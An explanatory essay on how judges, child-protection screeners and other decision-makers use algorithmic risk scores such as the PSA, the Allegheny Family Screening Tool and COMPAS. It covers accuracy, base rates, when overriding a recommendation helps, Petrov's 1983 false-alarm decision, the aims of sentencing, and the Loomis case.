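# Human judgement in AI-assisted decisions about sentencing and ambiguous incidents

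## How does a machine's recommendation enter a human decision?

Judges, child-protection workers, emergency dispatchers and security analysts now make many decisions with a computer's estimate in front of them. The estimate is usually a risk score, a number or category for how likely an outcome is, such as a new arrest or serious harm to a child. Many systems also turn the score into a recommendation, such as release or investigate. In the settings described here, a person still makes the decision and may depart from the recommendation. Researchers call such a departure an override. Much of the research on these systems is about what the person's reasoning contributes once they have seen the machine's output.

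These decisions have different purposes. Sentencing fixes a punishment after conviction. Under US federal law, its purposes include just punishment, deterrence, protection of the public, and training or treatment for the defendant (U.S. Code, *Imposition of a sentence*). Bail decisions settle where a defendant waits for trial and on what conditions. Triage determines which incoming reports someone will follow up. US child-protection agencies respond to about four million calls a year (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*) and cannot visit every family, so workers choose within minutes which ones to visit.

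Bail is the easiest of these decisions to study because the law narrows its aim. Under the federal standard, as set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings*, judges consider whether the defendant will come to court and whether release would endanger anyone. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, describe the judge's task as predicting whether the defendant will flee or commit another crime, not deciding guilt. New York law at the time allowed judges to consider only the risk of flight. Researchers can therefore check a release decision against whether the defendant later missed court or committed another crime. No such check exists for a sentence meant to reflect the seriousness of an offence. Even for bail, these outcomes don't fully capture a judge's aims, since a judge may also care about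 racial equity, or may fear a violent crime far more than a missed hearing.

### One defendant and one report

Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for stealing a car. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanor conviction, and he missed one court date last year. Many US courts would score him on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses nine factors to estimate three pretrial risks: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence.

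Anyone can calculate the defendant's scores from the tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). For the failure-to-appear score, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanor conviction and 2 for the missed court date, and these 4 points convert to a 4 on a scale of 1 to 6. For the new-arrest score, he gets 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanor conviction and 1 for the missed court date, and these 7 points convert to a 5. On the violence measure, he gets 2 points, too few to raise a flag. If police had arrested him after his 23rd birthday, his new-arrest score would have been 4.

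Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment* explains that each jurisdiction writes its own policy matching scores to conditions of release. The policy's thresholds turn the score, which is only an estimate, into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a fixed formula combines the three scores with other information, such as the county's resources and its tolerance of risk, and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release without a deposit. The judge sees that recommendation, hears both lawyers, perhaps reads the arresting officer's report, and decides. Over the next months, the court learns whether the defendant appears for hearings and whether police arrest him again.

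An incident report goes through much the same steps. Suppose a teacher calls the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, about a nine-year-old boy who comes to school hungry and unwashed. State law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse as the statute defines it. This report alleges neglect, so a call screener decides whether it should be investigated. The screener has the teacher's account and can look up the family in the county's linked records, which include earlier child-welfare cases and adults' arrests. Those records run to hundreds of items per case (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*), and few workers can weigh them systematically while calls are waiting.

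Since August 2016 a statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, has condensed the records into a score from 1 to 20. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) describes how the score is used. If it is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of the score. Investigation becomes the default, and a supervisor must approve any decision to dismiss the report. If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, the tool recommends dismissal, which the screener may disregard without approval. An investigator who never sees the score then visits the selected families at home. Screeners almost never learn how a case ended, so they have little chance to improve with practice.

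A default of this kind leaves staff considerable room to decide otherwise. From December 2016 to November 2018, staff followed it in 61% of the reports flagged for automatic investigation, according to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* currently describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, but Rittenhouse and colleagues give the predicted outcome as removal from the home. Caseworkers and a court decide whether to remove a child, so removal is a proxy for harm that also reflects their habits. Rearrest has a similar weakness as a measure of crime, because it depends partly on where police patrol.

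### Points tables and language models

The PSA assigns a fixed number of points to each of a short list of recorded facts and adds them up. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product and the best-known example in debates about algorithmic fairness, works in roughly the same way but uses broader inputs. The R Street Institute (2023), a think tank, lists criminal history, substance use, family, employment and education, and living situation among its categories, and notes that the company keeps the specifics secret. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS nevertheless point to something close to a simple additive formula. They found only one criminal-justice agency using a more elaborate machine-learning model for this purpose, the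 Pennsylvania parole board. In simulations, such models have not consistently outperformed the older methods, possibly because a handful of facts about age and criminal record contain few complex patterns.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can instead take in a police report, a victim's statement or the transcript of a call, and return a summary, a rating or a recommendation with reasons. They can therefore use details that a fixed list of factors leaves out, provided somebody wrote them down. But nobody can recompute the answer by hand, as the car thief's lawyer can with the PSA. A probability in a fluent paragraph also needs the same checking against outcomes as one from a points table.

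### What the machine receives and what the person sees

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use notation to distinguish the machine's prediction from the human's. Y is the outcome, such as a new arrest, and X is the set of recorded facts that the system receives. The machine's prediction is f(X), where f is the rule that turns facts into a score. The human's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where g is the person's own way of combining information, U is the set of facts that the person can see and the machine cannot, and ε represents irrelevant influences such as fatigue. The final decision, D, may also reflect aims other than prediction.

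For the 22-year-old man, X is the information in the PSA's factors. Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) tells staff to use only administrative records and to ignore anything the person says in an interview. A new job, or a sister in court offering him a room, therefore belongs to U. In the hotline case, the teacher's tone and the details of the account also belong to U if the score uses only the county's records.

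Which facts belong to X depends on the tool. Employment is part of U for a judge with a PSA score but part of X for a judge with a COMPAS score. U is harder to separate from ε. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count remorse as U and demeanour as noise, yet a judge has to infer remorse largely from demeanour. U and ε look identical in court data because both appear as decisions that the recorded facts don't explain. A judge may therefore override a recommendation because of good private information or a bad mood, and an observer can rarely tell which from a single case.

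### Errors, base rates and accuracy

Invented numbers can help explain the terms used to describe accuracy. Police rearrest 100 of 1,000 released defendants before trial, so the base rate is 10%. A tool has labelled 250 of the 1,000 as high risk.

| | Arrested again | Not arrested again | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 60 | 190 | 250 |
| Labelled low risk | 40 | 710 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

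The 190 people labelled high risk whom police did not arrest again are false positives, and the 40 labelled low risk whom police did arrest again are false negatives. The tool is right in 770 cases, or 77%, but labelling everybody low risk would be right in 90%. Lowering the threshold for "high risk" reduces false negatives and increases false positives, while raising it does the reverse. Where to set the threshold depends on how bad each error is, which statistics cannot determine.

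In the table, a defendant labelled high-risk has a 24% chance of a new arrest (60 out of 250). That figure depends heavily on the base rate. If only 2% of defendants were arrested again, and the tool still caught 60% of them and wrongly labelled 21% of the rest, the chance would be between 5 and 6%. Such low rates are normal for violence before trial. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, put violent rearrest at typically less than 1% to 3%. They argue, against critics who think such rare events unpredictable, that the instruments still do much better than chance. A tool can sort people well even if most of those it labels dangerous would have harmed nobody. Base rates can also be much higher. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, followed 1,770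 people, of whom 43% reoffended within two years. At that base rate, a person labelled high-risk by the invented tool would have about a 68% chance of reoffending.

Researchers mostly report the area under the curve, or AUC, to compare tools without choosing a threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The invented tool has an AUC of 0.69, counting ties as half.

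AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. Calibration measures whether its probabilities match actual reoffending rates. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk will reoffend. A tool that doubled every probability would keep the same AUC but mislead any judge who took its numbers literally. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, found calibration figures in only two of 36 validation studies, both for Static-99, an instrument for sexual reoffending. In one of these studies, of 17,455 men, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were.

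The same review gives the best available evidence on sentencing tools. In the 16 independent studies with more than 500 people, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Small studies and studies by a tool's own developers tended to report higher AUCs. Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 as at high risk of bias, often because researchers could see new offences only within one state. They add that the rating scale was designed for medicine and may be too strict here. For bail, *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six instruments, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUCs in that review ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

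The two reviews describe similar results very differently. The bail review calls its results "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues call theirs poor to moderate and decline to use verbal grades for AUC values because the published cut-offs for those grades disagree. The figures are a better guide than the labels. Given one defendant who will reoffend and one who will not, a typical instrument rates the first as higher risk about two times in three. That is useful, but it is wrong often enough that someone who knows more about the case may be able to do better.

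### Three separate questions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions: whether a tool predicts at all, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether people decide better when they have it. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. An instrument with an AUC of 0.70 may predict no better than an experienced judge. Even one that predicts better than judges may change nothing if they ignore it, or do harm if they stop checking other information, a failure known as automation bias. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's reading, the effects on judges' decisions have so far been modest at most.

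Answering all three questions means comparing the human-alone, AI-alone and human-with-AI arrangements described in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). This is difficult because outcomes are visible only for some cases, and earlier human decisions determined which ones, a problem known as selective labels. For example, a court finds out whether a released defendant was arrested again, but never what a jailed defendant would have done if free.

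If judges jailed defendants because of something in U, we can't fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that those defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this as a problem in addition to the missing outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds the difficulty wherever an earlier decision screens people in or out, not only in courts. At the Allegheny hotline, for example, investigators can report only on the homes that screeners chose to have visited.

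## What can a person notice in a hard case that a statistical pattern misses?

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave what became the standard example of a fact that overrides a statistical prediction. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance of a visit near zero, whereas a prediction based only on his past behaviour is still 90%. Recht (2025) retells the example in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. Researchers now use the term "broken-leg case" for any case in which one rare, decisive fact makes the usual prediction wrong.

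The broken leg is an extreme form of private information, the facts that only the person can see. If the 22-year-old car thief had been paralysed in a crash, his new-arrest score would mean very little, even though none of the PSA's nine factors would have changed. Most private information is much weaker. His sister's offer of a room makes him somewhat more likely to come to court, and a gang tattoo, an example from Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, might make a judge somewhat more worried about violence.

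A person can also notice that a fact used to calculate the score is wrong. Suppose the pending charge belongs to another man with the same name. Without it, the defendant's new-arrest points fall from 7 to 4. The judge only has to notice the error, and a clerk can correct the entry and recalculate the score. Missing facts are harder to spot, since a gap in the records can look like a clean history. A family that moved to Allegheny County last month may have a low score only because the county has few records about it.

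Sometimes the inputs are correct but the case differs from those used to build the tool. Recht notes that populations change faster than people update the rules, and some medical risk assessments stay the same for decades although they stop working well within years. If a court starts texting reminders to defendants, a court date missed before then may no longer predict much. A judge who knows this has reason to trust the failure-to-appear score less, but does not yet have a better number to replace it.

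Finally, a person can ask why a signal appeared. If the car thief missed last year's court date because he was in hospital, his absence is a poor guide to whether he will come next time. The boy in the hotline report may be unwashed because his parents neglect him, or because the water company has cut off the family's supply. The teacher would report the same thing in both cases, but the family would need different help in each.

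### Petrov and the five missiles

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had only minutes to judge whether a missile alert was real. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a secret control centre that received data from early-warning satellites over the United States. Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and the word "launch" lit up. Within minutes the system was reporting five American missiles. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest", and the duty officer was supposed to base his decision on the computer readouts. Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had happened 23 minutes later, he knew he had been right.

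Petrov gave several reasons over the years for doubting the satellite alert. Radar operators, whose readings were separate from it, told him that they saw no missiles. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that he found it odd that the United States would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he did not entirely trust the recently installed detection system. The strength of the alert also bothered him, because it had passed 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that this was possible in the circumstances. The real cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which a computer program should have filtered out. Petrov had worked out that something was probably wrong without knowing the cause.

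None of these reasons was as conclusive as a broken leg. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) points out that the radar could pick up missiles only well after a launch, so it would probably have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack either. Petrov put the odds at 50-50 and told the BBC that he was never sure. He also thought luck had played a part. His colleagues were professional soldiers with no civilian education, and he believed that any of them would have reported an attack. If he was right about them, the same evidence would have led to opposite decisions depending on who was on duty. Researchers call this kind of variation noise.

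The consequences are also in dispute. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on nuclear forces, says in the Los Angeles Times article that the Soviet leadership would have waited for radar confirmation anyway. People also tell the story because Petrov was right. It proves that a person can catch an error in a result that a machine has rated as near certain, but we would need many cases to know how often people with similar doubts are right.

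### The evidence for the formula

Meehl accepted that people can notice unusual facts. He wanted to know how often they are right when they think they have noticed one, and he thought the only way to find out was to count. His book ends with the line "always the actuary will have the final word", which Recht quotes.

The research that followed compares clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts informally, with statistical prediction (also called mechanical or actuarial), in which a fixed rule combines them. The rule can be very crude. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors and added up the results. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, only one committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. On each kind of prediction, Burgess's method did about as well as the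 better of two prison psychiatrists. It also produced a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes 743 decisions by the Pennsylvania parole board in the late 1970s. Interviewers met the prisoners, read their files and rated their risk, and the board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one case. About a quarter of the men released failed on parole within a year. The interviewers' ratings hardly predicted which men would fail. The highest correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula that used only part of the interviewers' information (the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules) did better, though its correlation of 0.22 was still poor.

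This comparison has a selective-labels problem, because the prisoners whom the interviewers thought most dangerous mostly stayed in prison, where nobody could check whether those predictions were right. The board released about 85% of the men, so the missing cases are fairly few, but they could still make the interviewers look less accurate than they were. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge the objection but answer that critics need a different excuse for each study, while the results consistently favour statistical methods. In another study, loan officers judged which 30 of 60 companies would go bankrupt and were right 74% of the time, compared with 82% for a formula.

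*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is the best-known summary of the evidence, a meta-analysis of studies of human health and behaviour. It found that mechanical prediction, which uses a formula, was about 10% more accurate on average than clinical prediction, which relies on expert judgement. But the formula did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. A second meta-analysis, which Recht summarises, covered 48 predictions and found that 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the clinician. A formula is therefore a good default and often cheaper, but experts sometimes do as well or better.

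Despite these averages, people could still improve on a formula if they followed it most of the time and overrode it only for exceptions. The usual objection is that people see too many exceptions. In one experiment that Dawes and colleagues describe, participants picked the winners of past baseball awards after learning a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. Always following the rule would have given 14 correct answers. Baseball experts and non-experts both averaged fewer, and the experts did worse than the non-experts, apparently because they departed from the rule more often. An earlier study of psychiatric diagnosis had also found that experts who knew a simple rule did worse than the rule. Dawes and colleagues concede that researchers have tested this arrangement in only a few settings.

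Robyn Dawes ran a test on his colleagues in the psychology department at the University of Oregon, which had decided to reject graduate applicants automatically if their grades and test scores were too low. He secretly sent the admissions committee some of the rejected applications, choosing applicants who seemed to have a strength that the numbers did not reflect. The committee did not notice, and rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every such applicant below the cut-off, someone above it had a comparable strength, so a strength can look exceptional only because the formula leaves it out.

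### How often must an override be right?

A hypothetical tool gives yes-or-no recommendations in 1,000 cases and is right in 800. A person overrides 100 of the 1,000 recommendations. Since there are only two answers, each override either corrects an error or introduces one. If the person picks the 100 cases at random, about 20 of the recommendations will have been wrong and 80 right, so accuracy falls from 80% to about 74% (800 + 20 − 80 = 740 correct decisions). If 60 of the 100 were wrong, accuracy rises to 82% (800 + 60 − 40 = 820).

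More generally, let w be the share of overridden recommendations that were wrong. A hundred overrides change the number of correct decisions by 100w − 100(1 − w), or 100(2w − 1), so they raise accuracy only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. A person can therefore have real insight into the tool's errors and still lower accuracy. For example, someone who finds errors at twice the rate expected by chance, so that 40 of the 100 overridden recommendations were wrong, lowers accuracy to 78%.

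Overriding a tool also requires stronger evidence as the tool becomes more accurate. When a tool is right 80% of the time, correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so a fact justifies an override only if it is more than four times as likely to turn up in a case the tool gets wrong as in one it gets right. For a tool that is right 90% of the time, the fact must be more than nine times as likely. A broken leg easily meets this standard, but a sister with a spare room may not. These ratios are averages, and weaker evidence is enough when the tool's output indicates a close call.

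So far every error has counted the same, which can lead to strange advice. With the invented tool from the earlier table, a judge could raise accuracy from 77% to 90% by overriding every high-risk label, but would then miss all 100 people whom police arrested again. Few courts would want that, because they do not think missing one of these people is only as bad as wrongly labelling someone high-risk.

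Whether a screener should override the tool depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Let M be the harm from a miss, such as dismissing a report about a child in danger, and F the harm from a false alarm, such as investigating a family that has done nothing wrong. Suppose the tool recommends dismissal, the screener investigates instead, and w is the probability that the recommendation was wrong. The override prevents M if the recommendation was wrong and causes F if it was right, so it is worth making when wM > (1 − w)F, or equivalently when w > F/(F + M). If the tool instead recommends an investigation and the screener dismisses the report, the condition becomes w > M/(F + M).

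| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Overriding "dismiss" pays if the chance of error is above | Overriding "investigate" pays if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times as high | 20% | 80% |
| 9 times as high | 10% | 90% |

If a miss is four times as bad as a needless investigation, a screener who investigates against the tool's advice can be wrong in nearly four cases out of five and still do some good. But the screener needs a reason to think the chance that the tool is wrong in this case is above 20%. If the tool's designer weighed the two errors as the screener does, the tool's threshold already reflects that misses are worse, so a screener who overrides a dismissal for that reason alone counts the same harm twice.

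Petrov's 50-50 estimate would justify either choice if the two errors were equally harmful, so whether he should have overridden the alarm depends on which was worse, reporting an attack that was not happening or dismissing one that was. If a false report could have started a nuclear war, he was right to take the risk. If Dvorkin is right that the leadership would have waited for the radar, a false report would have done much less harm and the case for overriding was weaker. Petrov said he had no time to think about starting a world war and was only trying to decide how reliable the computer's information was.

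### Is the difference information or reasoning?

People also judge by patterns from past cases, so the common claim that a machine matches patterns while a person understands the case has never described people very well. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill, whom Recht quotes, argued in 1952 that doctors choose treatments by what they have seen happen before, even if only in two or three patients. An experienced judge who has a bad feeling about a defendant is presumably also drawing on past cases, without a record of how they ended. The claim was a fair description of the technology in 1954, when Meehl wrote that "noticing the unusual" was not yet characteristic of statistical techniques.

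Researchers have also split experts' predictions into a part that a simple weighted sum of the facts can reproduce, a random part, and a consistent remainder that might be intuition or a feel for how facts fit together. Dawes and colleagues report that only the weighted-sum part was related to accuracy. These studies used facts already coded as numbers, so they provide little evidence about a judge who hears a new explanation in court. But they do count against the idea that experts see patterns in a file that a formula cannot capture.

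Pattern-matching no longer clearly separates machines from people, because language models can also read a case file, pick out an odd detail and suggest what may have caused it. How accurately they do so in real cases is a separate question. Recht observes that the range of material a machine can read is growing every day. In practice, only a person could once use a hospital note about a broken leg, but now a machine may be able to read it too.

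It is more useful to ask whether the person knows something that the machine doesn't, or does something better with the same facts. Recht argues that once we agree to judge predictions by their average success, statistical prediction comes out best almost by definition. Suppose 100 defendants have identical recorded facts, and police arrest 24 of them again. Each forecast is scored by the square of its distance from the outcome, counting an arrest as 1 and no arrest as 0, so lower scores are better. The best single forecast for the group is 24%, with an average score of 0.182. Anyone who has only those facts must give all 100 the same forecast, and so cannot beat that score.

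Additional information can improve the forecasts. Suppose a judge learns that 20 of the 100 people have stable housing, and police later rearrest one of those 20 and 23 of the other 80. Forecasting 5% for the first group and 29% for the second lowers the score to 0.173. A formula given the housing information would improve by the same amount.

Reasoning is more useful when there are too few similar cases to supply a rate. Petrov used both reasoning and information that the computer lacked. Engineers could have fed the computer the radar report. The computer already displayed the number of missiles, but Petrov added an argument about what an American attack would look like. He had no past attacks to count, and although his argument was plausible, nobody could check how often arguments like it are right.

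Most studies cannot separate the effect of extra information from that of better reasoning. Dawes and colleagues point out that when a person has more information than a formula and still does worse, the result clearly favours the formula, but when the person does better, either the extra information or better reasoning may explain it. They mention two medical studies in which doctors who had seen the patients beat a formula. A later version of one of the formulas was better than doctors at predicting which intensive-care patients would survive.

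They advise adding whatever the expert notices to the model, including an overall impression, and testing whether it helps. Experts are often good at judging the individual factors that a model combines. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, pathologists' overall ratings of severity had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the same pathologists' ratings of nine features of the biopsy slides modestly predicted survival.

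This advice suits facts that come up often, such as housing or remorse, but not the broken leg, which is too rare for anyone to estimate its weight from past cases. A court or agency can instead count how often a particular person is right when they call a case an exception. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) measured this for bail judges in one large US city and found that 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made good use of private information.

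## Why is a sentence more than a forecast of reoffending?

A sentence is harder to check against outcomes than a bail decision. Even a judge with a perfect forecast of the defendant's future crimes would have to decide how much punishment to impose.

Lawyers usually name four aims of punishment. Desert, also called retribution, means that the punishment should fit the seriousness of the crime and the offender's blame for it. Deterrence means using fear of the penalty to discourage crime by this offender or others. Incapacitation means locking people up so that they cannot commit crimes outside. Rehabilitation means changing offenders so that they stop offending. Incapacitation depends most directly on a forecast of reoffending. A forecast can also help a court decide who needs treatment, but it has no bearing on what someone deserves for a crime already committed.

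### One young defendant, four aims

Suppose a court convicts the 22-year-old car thief. His age added 2 points to his new-arrest score on the PSA, a bail tool, and age also matters a great deal in tools that courts use at sentencing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) analysed the COMPAS scores of 4,020 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Age alone explained 57% of the variation in the score for violent reoffending, while the current charge and criminal record together explained about 20%. Eighteen-year-olds scored twice as high on average as 40-year-olds. Part of age's apparent effect may be due to things that go with youth, such as unemployment, which the data did not include. Age explained 27% of the variation in the general reoffending score.

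The thief's youth is a reason for a longer sentence if the judge cares only about incapacitation, but for a shorter one if the judge cares about desert. The US Supreme Court has repeatedly described juveniles as less blameworthy than adults, and Stevenson and Slobogin argue that this reasoning does not stop applying at 18. Rehabilitation also favours leniency, because young people have better prospects of reform. Deterrence is less clear, because impulsive young people respond weakly to the threat of punishment, but a harsh sentence might still deter others. The thief's risk score does not measure that effect.

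Even when the purpose of a sentence is incapacitation, a risk score is not enough to set its length. Average scores fall steeply between the ages of 18 and 30, so a ten-year sentence would hold the thief well past the age at which he is most dangerous. To choose between two years and ten, the judge needs to know how his risk will change and how prison will affect it, but the score estimates only his risk today.

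Courts have not settled how to weigh a young offender's higher risk of reoffending against their lesser blame. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a review of about 60 studies of age and sentence length, of which 57% found that older offenders received shorter sentences and 40% found that they received longer ones. Judges in Virginia have often been lenient to young defendants whom a risk tool rated as high risk. A judge can weigh risk against blame only if they know that youth is behind the rating. Stevenson and Slobogin worry that "high risk" sounds like a judgement of someone's character, so a judge may unknowingly treat youth as a reason for more blame. They want tools to show which factors contributed most to each score, though judges would still have to decide whether risk or blame matters more.

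One common compromise is to base the upper and lower limits of a sentence on what the offender deserves, and let predicted risk influence where the sentence falls within them. In *Sentenced by Algorithm*, the federal judge Jed Rakoff (2021) objects that even then, the extra time is punishment for crimes the defendant has not committed. But federal law requires judges to consider the need to protect the public from a defendant's further crimes, so they cannot refuse to predict. Before algorithms, most judges based their predictions on age and criminal record, a method Rakoff calls "educated guesswork at best". His objection to the extra time therefore applies whether a judge or an algorithm makes the prediction.

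### Must a sentence respond to the individual?

Some people argue that a score could never settle a sentence, even if everyone agreed on the aims. Their argument has four premises:

1. General rules fit the usual case and go wrong in some unusual ones.
2. The state owes each person it punishes attention to that person's own character and circumstances.
3. Statistics about a group cannot by themselves justify treating one of its members worse.
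4. A risk score is a general rule made from statistics about a group.

It would follow that somebody has to consider the defendant as an individual before the state punishes him.

The point about general rules comes from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. He says that every law is general, but that for some matters no general statement is correct. Lawmakers know this and write for the usual case. Equity, in his sense, corrects the law where it fails because it is general, and the judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if present. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of a stone.

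Aristotle was surely right that rules have exceptions, but that doesn't mean judges can recognise them. The baseball experts who did worse than a simple rule show how easily people see exceptions that aren't there. Aristotle's judge also has less freedom than it may appear, because the judge must follow what the lawmaker would have wanted rather than personal preference.

The best-known legal authority for considering the individual in sentencing is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976). North Carolina had made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. James Woodson had been drinking on the day of a robbery. According to the prosecution's evidence, an accomplice, Luby Waxton, hit him and threatened to kill him to make him come along, and Woodson stayed in the car as a lookout while Waxton shot and killed a shop cashier. Woodson was sentenced to death, while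 another robber who had gone into the shop with Waxton pleaded guilty to lesser offences and received at least 20 years in prison.

The court struck down the law by five votes to four. Three of the five justices wrote that it treated convicted people as a "faceless, undifferentiated mass" and left no room for compassion or for anything that might lessen a person's blame. They limited this reasoning to the death penalty and called individual treatment in other sentences enlightened policy, not a constitutional requirement. *Woodson* therefore gives a judge a moral reason to consider the car thief's circumstances, but it does not establish that the Constitution requires it.

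### Can statistics about a group be enough?

*Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) gave philosophers a standard example for the premise about group statistics. A taxi weaving across the road forces Mrs. Smith to swerve and crash. She can't tell whose taxi it was, but the town has only two taxi companies, Red Cab and Green Cab, and Red Cab runs six of every ten taxis. A civil court normally requires her to show only that Red Cab was more likely than not responsible, and the chance that it was is 60%. Yet most people think she should not win on this evidence.

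In another of Thomson's examples, described in MIT OpenCourseWare's notes *Thomson, ‘Liability and Individualized Evidence’*, a pellet hits a man and there is a 95% chance that it came from a gunman called Tice. The question is whether a court should convict Tice of murder or only attempted murder. A higher probability does not remove the discomfort.

Thomson argues that evidence about an individual must have the right causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a witness saw a red taxi, the taxi's colour helped cause the testimony, but the accident did not help cause Red Cab's share of the town's taxis. In *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, Enoch and Fisher instead propose testing whether the evidence is sensitive to the truth. If a green taxi had caused the crash, the witness would probably have said so, but the 60% figure would have been the same.

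Neither explanation is generally accepted. In *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, Schmalbeck replied to Thomson that her main argument did not convince him, though he was far from sure that she was wrong. In *Knowledge, individualised evidence and luck*, Mortini (2022) argues that the causal account, the sensitivity account and a third account, based on whether a belief could easily have been false, all fail.

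There is also a simple case for using the statistics. In 100 accidents like Mrs. Smith's, a court would be right about 60 times if it always blamed Red Cab, compared with about 40 if it always dismissed the claim. But Red Cab would pay for all 100 accidents and Green Cab for none. Driving more carefully would not protect Red Cab, because its liability would depend on the size of its fleet.

These examples concern past events, whereas a risk score concerns crimes that may never happen. A future crime cannot have caused today's evidence, though the two may still be causally linked if, say, the defendant has written down a plan he intends to carry out. But most evidence about future crime, including a psychiatrist's opinion or a judge's reading of the record, has no stronger causal link to it than a risk score does. If Thomson's standard applied to predictions, it would exclude nearly all of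 them, whoever made them.

Critics of the premise go further and say that all judgement of individuals uses generalisations. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer defended this view in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). We believe the witness who saw a red taxi because people usually get colours right in decent light. A judge who thinks the thief's new job will keep him out of trouble relies on a belief about people with jobs. A judge who learns more about him still generalises, but from a smaller and more relevant group.

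I think this reply defeats the premise in its strong form.

Which generalisations a court may use against someone is partly a moral question. A 22-year-old car thief chose to steal cars but did not choose his age, so a court can reasonably give his record more weight than his age, even if age predicts reoffending better. He should also be able to see the facts against him and answer them.

This narrower claim does not require a human judge. Designers could leave age out of a formula, though this would make it somewhat less accurate, and a machine that read the whole case file might consider more of the thief's circumstances than a busy judge does. The case for a human decision-maker needs a different basis, such as who can be held responsible for the sentence.

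### What the Loomis court allowed

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered these arguments in a case involving an actual risk score, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His COMPAS report rated him high risk for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The sentencing judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

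Loomis argued that using the score denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure, for three reasons. The company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret, so he could not check its accuracy. The score was based on data about groups, so he was not sentenced as an individual. The calculation also took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. It said that Loomis could check the report's questions and answers about his record and argue that the score was wrong. That is only a partial answer, because he could not see how much each fact counted, including his age. The court said that using group data would be a problem if the score determined the sentence, but that as one factor among several the score gave the judge more complete information. It accepted the use of sex because men reoffend more often than women and a tool that ignored this would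 misclassify both.

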